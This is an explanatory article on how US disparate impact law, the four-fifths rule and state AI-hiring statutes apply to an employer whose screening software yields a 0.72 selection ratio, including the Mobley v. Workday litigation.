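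They read the disparate impact provisions of Title VII narrowly, as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but do not conclude that the provisions are void. The phrase comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. They model this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

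This reading changes every step of a claim. For the employer whose software produced a ratio of 0.72, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Step | Uniform Guidelines | Justice Department opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a disparity | Agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact | The plaintiff must plead and prove that the particular practice caused the gap |
| Justifying the practice | The employer produces evidence of validity | Selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and the employer need only show that this one is rational, convenient or helpful |
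| Considering alternatives | An employer validating a procedure should look for equally valid ones with less adverse impact | The plaintiff must prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking its cost into account |

The second row matters most because, under the opinion, only an irrational or arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. A vendor could probably meet that standard by explaining why a feature such as work history might predict performance, without testing whether it does.

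The standard is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The requirements the lawyers call presumptively job-related include aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two that the Supreme Court struck down at Duke Power. Under the new standard, the vice-president's untested belief that they would improve the workforce might have been enough to justify them. The lawyers reply that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts do look suspicious, but the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against the company.

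The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a second obstacle because it requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to reversing this. The Act also requires courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. The lawyers nevertheless quote *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, including in its cost. The passage first appeared in Justice O'Connor's opinion in an earlier case, *Watson*, but only four justices joined that part.

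Their criticism of the validation rules is more persuasive. They count 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance, 19 for one showing that a test samples the work, and 25 for one showing that it measures a trait the job requires. Industrial psychologists made similar complaints about cost in the 1970s. The burden is a good reason to accept simpler evidence, especially from small employers, but it does not justify requiring almost none.

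The opinion does not discuss the 0.8 threshold, although the threshold weakens one of its main points. The lawyers object that virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact on some group, so the Guidelines bring race into nearly every decision. But the agencies generally ignored ratios above 0.8, so a small disparity usually did not require an employer to do anything.

The lawyers are also clear that disparate impact law protects majority groups. If the software had selected 36 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, white applicants could bring the same claim. The Guidelines would treat the two cases alike, but software that follows Feldman and colleagues' definition would report a ratio of 1.39 and no disparate impact.

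### The former officials' reply

Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who both once chaired the EEOC, joined other former agency leaders in a rebuttal dated 1 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) sets out their five main arguments.

The first concerns the text of Title VII, which the Justice Department describes as a ban on decisions made because of race, sex or another protected attribute. The former leaders point out that since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. This is their strongest argument, because the Supreme Court relied on the same provision in *Teal* to protect the employees whom the examination had excluded. The Court has read the provision to cover effects since *Griggs*, which weakens any answer from the Justice Department's lawyers that the deprivation must still be "because of" race.

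The former leaders also object that the opinion relies on Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority resolved the same conflict. But the majority was interpreting Title VII when it adopted its "strong basis in evidence" standard, and it expressly left open whether acting on race under that standard would be constitutional. The former leaders therefore overstate the precedents when they present the constitutional question as settled.

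They argue that presuming tests to be job-related contradicts the statute and the case law. They also argue that *Callais* has little bearing on employment, because it concerned legislators who deliberately drew a congressional district by race. And they criticise the Justice Department for offering no evidence that disparate impact law pushes employers into decisions based on race. Employers have sometimes responded that way, as New York did when it adjusted the scores in *Bushey*. But neither side has shown how often this happens compared with how often employers drop a useless requirement, which helps applicants of every race.

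Finally, they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine whether automated systems create unjustified barriers, and warn that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use unvalidated AI tools. The concern is reasonable, because a law limited to probable intent would miss many cases in which software disadvantages a group without anyone intending it.

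### What a private plaintiff can do with 0.72

A rejected applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, usually within 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC does not have to agree with the claim. Once it issues a notice of the right to sue, the applicant can sue in federal court, where the judge applies the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents.

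The ratio of 0.72 would help such a plaintiff establish a prima facie case. The gap is 4.4 standard deviations, well beyond the two or three that courts look for, and the ratio is below four-fifths, which helps in circuits that also want practical significance. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.62 to 0.84, so the employer could argue that the true ratio might be above 0.8. That argument is weak against a claim that the software disadvantages Black applicants, because the whole interval is well below 1.

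Judges can keep using the four-fifths rule after the EEOC withdraws it, because they never treated it as more than a rule of thumb. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will still find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive. An employer that threw away its validation studies because of the rescission might still need them to defend itself.

As of summer 2026, no court had addressed the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, according to Epstein Becker Green. Crowell & Moring expects future challenges to disparate impact liability to use the department's arguments. A district judge would have difficulty accepting them while *Griggs* stands, but an employer that loses in district court can appeal, and the current Supreme Court might be receptive.

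In practice, losing the federal investigator hurts plaintiffs more. The EEOC could demand an employer's records and calculate the ratio itself. A private plaintiff usually gets those records only through discovery, after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The opinion would make that harder by requiring plaintiffs, at the start, to identify the practice and plausibly allege that it caused the disparity. Someone rejected by software may not know which tool the employer used, let alone how it treated other applicants.

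### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case is Derek Mobley's against Workday, which sells hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after employers that use the software rejected more than 100 of his applications. Workday does not do the hiring, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let claims proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action for age discrimination, so that other applicants could learn of the case and join.

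In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called the argument "odd" because it would seem to leave the California company subject to the laws of all 50 states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Later that month Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

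The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). If Workday wins, members of the collective would have to sue individually, and few are likely to do so over one rejected application.

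The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday replies that two companies built the features on different data and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years.

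This is the pooling problem on a very large scale, because a single ratio for all employers could show a disparity that did not exist at any of them, or hide one that did. Statisticians can avoid this by comparing older and younger applicants within each vacancy and then combining the results, but they can use the combined figure to answer the legal question only if the same practice applied to every vacancy. Workday's point about configuration is therefore serious, though it would be weaker if the records showed that the features ranked applicants in much the same way for most customers.

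The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that statute out of its opinion because age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race. A court could therefore adopt the whole opinion without affecting the age claim, which covers the largest group of people now in the case. However, the four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups but not age. A defendant can also answer an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is an easier defence than business necessity.

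### The records the ratio needs

In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual demographic reports it collects. The best known, the EEO-1, requires private employers with 100 or more employees to count them by job category, sex, race and national origin. The requirement is 60 years old and applies to tens of thousands of employers (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). The EEOC (2026) considers the reports potentially unconstitutional, unnecessary for enforcing the law, and more burdensome than their benefits justify. It estimates that they cost employers about $273 million a year and take about 5.2 million hours to complete.

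Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, defended the reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she argued that disparate impact analyses, validation studies and employers' own assessments all depend on demographic data. Lucas answered by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

Nobody could calculate the 0.72 from an EEO-1 report, because the form counts employees, not applicants. A report might show that 10 percent of a company's clerks are Black, but not how many Black people applied or how many the software rejected. An investigator can use the reports to compare a company's workforce with others in the same industry and area, and ask for applicant records if the figures are unusual.

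The separate plan to repeal the Guidelines' record-keeping rules threatens the ratio more directly, since those rules require employers to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that stopped asking applicants for this information would have no ratio to report. A plaintiff's expert would then have to infer race from names or addresses, and errors in doing so usually make selection rates look more equal than they are. The duty to keep these records remains until the EEOC completes the repeal, and an employer facing a lawsuit must preserve relevant records even if the repeal goes through.

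Weinberg (2026) reports in *News & Commentary* that a directive effective on 23 November 2026 ended federal agencies' duty to report workforce data by race, national origin and sex. It also dropped the requirement that they analyse whether barriers were excluding particular groups.

### State and city law

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate impact liability in December 2025, citing the executive order as a reason, and that Illinois passed a law codifying such liability. California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Minnesota already recognised disparate impact claims.

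California published the 80 percent figure in 1972, and its law still recognises the figure more clearly than any other state's. Its employment regulations adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference, including the four-fifths rule. Rules on automated decision systems that took effect in October 2025 also make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence to one. A court may consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. An employer that measured a ratio of 0.72 and investigated the cause would be in a better position than one that ignored the result or never tested.

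An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions. The amendment sets no ratio and doesn't require testing for bias, so a ratio of 0.72 would be evidence of a discriminatory effect but wouldn't create a presumption.

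New York State's amendment allows a claim based on a practice's discriminatory effect without proof of intent, and does not specify a percentage either. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.72, comply with the city law, and still face a claim under the state amendment.

New Jersey's disparate impact rules cover automated hiring tools, as well as housing and lending. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 while argument over its terms continued, so employers there may need to confirm which version is in force. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026 and, according to Mills, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination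 claim.

The federal statutes on housing and credit contain no four-fifths rule. A lender that tests its loan approvals against 0.8 is using a figure from employment law, and a ratio of 0.72 would have no special status in a claim against the lender.

### Acting on a ratio of 0.72

The employer's safest response is to find out why the gap exists and whether the software predicts job performance. Neither requires changing anyone's result. If one requirement causes most of the gap and doesn't predict performance, the employer can drop it for all future applicants. The National Law Review recommends doing this analysis through a lawyer, because a plaintiff might otherwise obtain it.

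Choosing between two models is harder. Suppose the employer finds another model that predicts performance equally well and has a ratio of 0.85. The employer could lose a disparate impact case under Title VII if it refuses to adopt that model. *Ricci* suggests that an employer may consider the effect on different races while it is still designing a test. But the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, the employer could face a claim whether or not it switches models. The Office's opinion still allows a plaintiff to win by proposing an equally effective alternative, but it does not explain how an employer could adopt one because of its smaller racial impact without committing what the Office considers intentional discrimination.

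An employer can reduce this risk by comparing models before anyone applies and recording its race-neutral reasons for choosing one, such as accuracy, cost, or fewer inputs that lack a clear link to the job. It should not move the cut-off for one racial group or reorder a finished list to reach a ratio of 0.8. Both practices were risky before 2025, and they are now the kind that the federal government is most interested in bringing cases against.
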